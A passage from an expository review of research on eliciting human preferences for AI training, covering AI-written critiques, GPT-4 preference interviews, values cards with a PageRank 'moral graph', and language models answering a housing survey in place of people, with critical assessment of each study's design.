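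These are large gains, but the annotators liked the results at least as much when the researchers replaced the reasons with regularisation, a common technique that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Regularisation alone gave preference rates of 68.3% and 81.8%, while combining it with reasons gave 67.2% and 80.0%. The reasons seem to have made up for a weakness in the basic method that a developer could also fix without them. The study measured success with direct comparisons, so it couldn't detect an improvement that people would recognise only after thinking about their reasons.

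With an AI critique, annotators don't have to write anything, but the critique can change their choice. In a similar experiment by Palta and colleagues, AI-written reasons changed people's ratings of everyday answers. They chose GPT-4o to write the reasons because four annotators most often picked its explanations as the best and most believable. This method suited a study of whether AI-written reasons can influence people, but a developer who chose a critic the same way would risk selecting it for persuasiveness. The training data would contain only the final choices, not how much the critic had affected them.

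### Interviews about preferences

An interview can reveal a general view that would take many comparisons to infer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

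In some interviews, GPT-4 asked open questions, such as how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread. In others, it asked only yes-or-no questions or made up specific cases for people to judge. One participant said that stealing bread to feed his family probably wouldn't be a problem, but stealing it to get back at the company that made it would be. Comparing two replies probably wouldn't reveal that distinction unless someone had thought of it beforehand.

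GPT-4 then read the transcript and predicted how the person would judge new cases. The researchers checked its predictions against the person's own judgements. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead or, in the article task, labelled example articles. The study had 388 participants.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the researchers also gave credit for speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference for the moral question was not statistically reliable. In the article task, open questions did reliably better than labelling examples. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

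The paragraphs gave weak results partly because people left things out or got them wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Ellis and Huang also found that people have trouble turning their preferences into prompts. A question about a particular case can remind people of an exception.

The 2023 study used a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, so its results provide little evidence about how well current systems would conduct an interview. A more important limitation is that Li and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's direct answers about new cases. If someone's direct answers about theft were biased, an interview that brought out her considered view could score lower for failing to predict the bias. The study therefore shows that interviews can help an AI system predict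 direct answers, but it doesn't show that they come closer to what people would think after reflection.

The researchers also compared the participants GPT-4 had interviewed with those who had written a paragraph, and found no sign that the interview had changed people's judgements. This eases the concern that the interviewer steered the answers, and suggests that five minutes of questions didn't lead people to revise their views.

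The transcripts served only as instructions for GPT-4 and were not used to train a reward model. A developer could train one by having an AI system predict each person's choices between replies and using the predictions as training data, but that data would include any mistakes in the predictions.

### Asking which values should guide a reply

People can also say what an AI system should care about when it answers, instead of judging its answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

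A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what an AI system should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices in the participant's own life and what had mattered in them. It then wrote a values card, a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. One card on abortion was about encouraging a girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. According to the researchers, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

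Participants then read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. They said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. When most people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value ranks highly if people consider it wiser than other values that also rank highly.

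A typical participant took 15 minutes to complete the session, which used about 35,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) per person. At the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, this would cost $3 a person, excluding the model.

Klingefjord and colleagues judged the graph mainly by whether participants approved of it. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. These results are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the values are right.

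The researchers also looked for signs that the method brings out relevant experience. Among people who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and people who have faced a decision aren't necessarily better at judging how to advise others.

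The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read an argument for one side before they voted. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could measure this by showing some participants the reverse story, in which the person moves from the supposedly wiser value back to the other one. If people approved of both stories about equally often, the arrow would reflect the storytelling rather than the values. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the same kind of check by offering people the opposite of each rule about gambles.

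The 2024 study didn't train a system on the graph. The researchers suggest that annotators, or an AI system, could score each reply by how well it follows the top-ranked value for the situation. An annotator would then decide whether a reply encourages the girl to make her own choice, which is easier than deciding whether the reply is good. Participants would already have made the difficult judgement about what matters during the interviews and votes.

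### AI systems that answer in place of people

The format of a question can also affect the answers when an AI system acts as the annotator. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that stood in for respondents to an American survey about affordable housing. Each model received a profile, such as a Republican renter, and reported how much it supported a new development either two miles or an eighth of a mile from home.

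Three fairly small models answered the same questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. Each format with an explanation provided 360 answers per model to compare with the choices alone. The last column of the table shows the average change in support on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Model | Different choice when the explanation came after | Different choice when the explanation came first | Average change when the explanation came first |
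|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

Some of these differences are noise, because the models generate text partly at random and might have answered differently if asked the same question again. The answers given before an explanation provide a rough estimate of this noise. By that estimate, noise could account for most of the changes in Phi-4's answers. Those changes also went in both directions about equally, with 15.3% of choices becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive. Qwen's and Gemma's answers changed far more often when the explanation came first, and on average they became less supportive, as expected from a format bias.

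All three models mentioned distance more often when the explanation came first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have made it count for more in the choice, much as writing reasons may have led the women in the poster study to give more weight to what was easy to describe. The experiment didn't test this, and the text a model writes doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

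These results apply only to models, because the 843 human respondents answered an ordinary survey that didn't ask for a rationale. The models were also poor substitutes for people. Qwen came closest to the human difference between owners and renters, but within a typical group its answers varied only about a tenth as much as people's. Cai and colleagues therefore give no reason to expect that 20% to 35% of people would change their minds if they had to explain themselves first.

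The effect of question format on models matters in itself to a developer who uses AI annotators, because the models' choices become the training data. At the 1.3 cents per comparison that Bansal and colleagues paid in 2023, measuring the effect with 360 comparisons in each of two formats would cost less than $10, though longer answers with explanations would raise the price.
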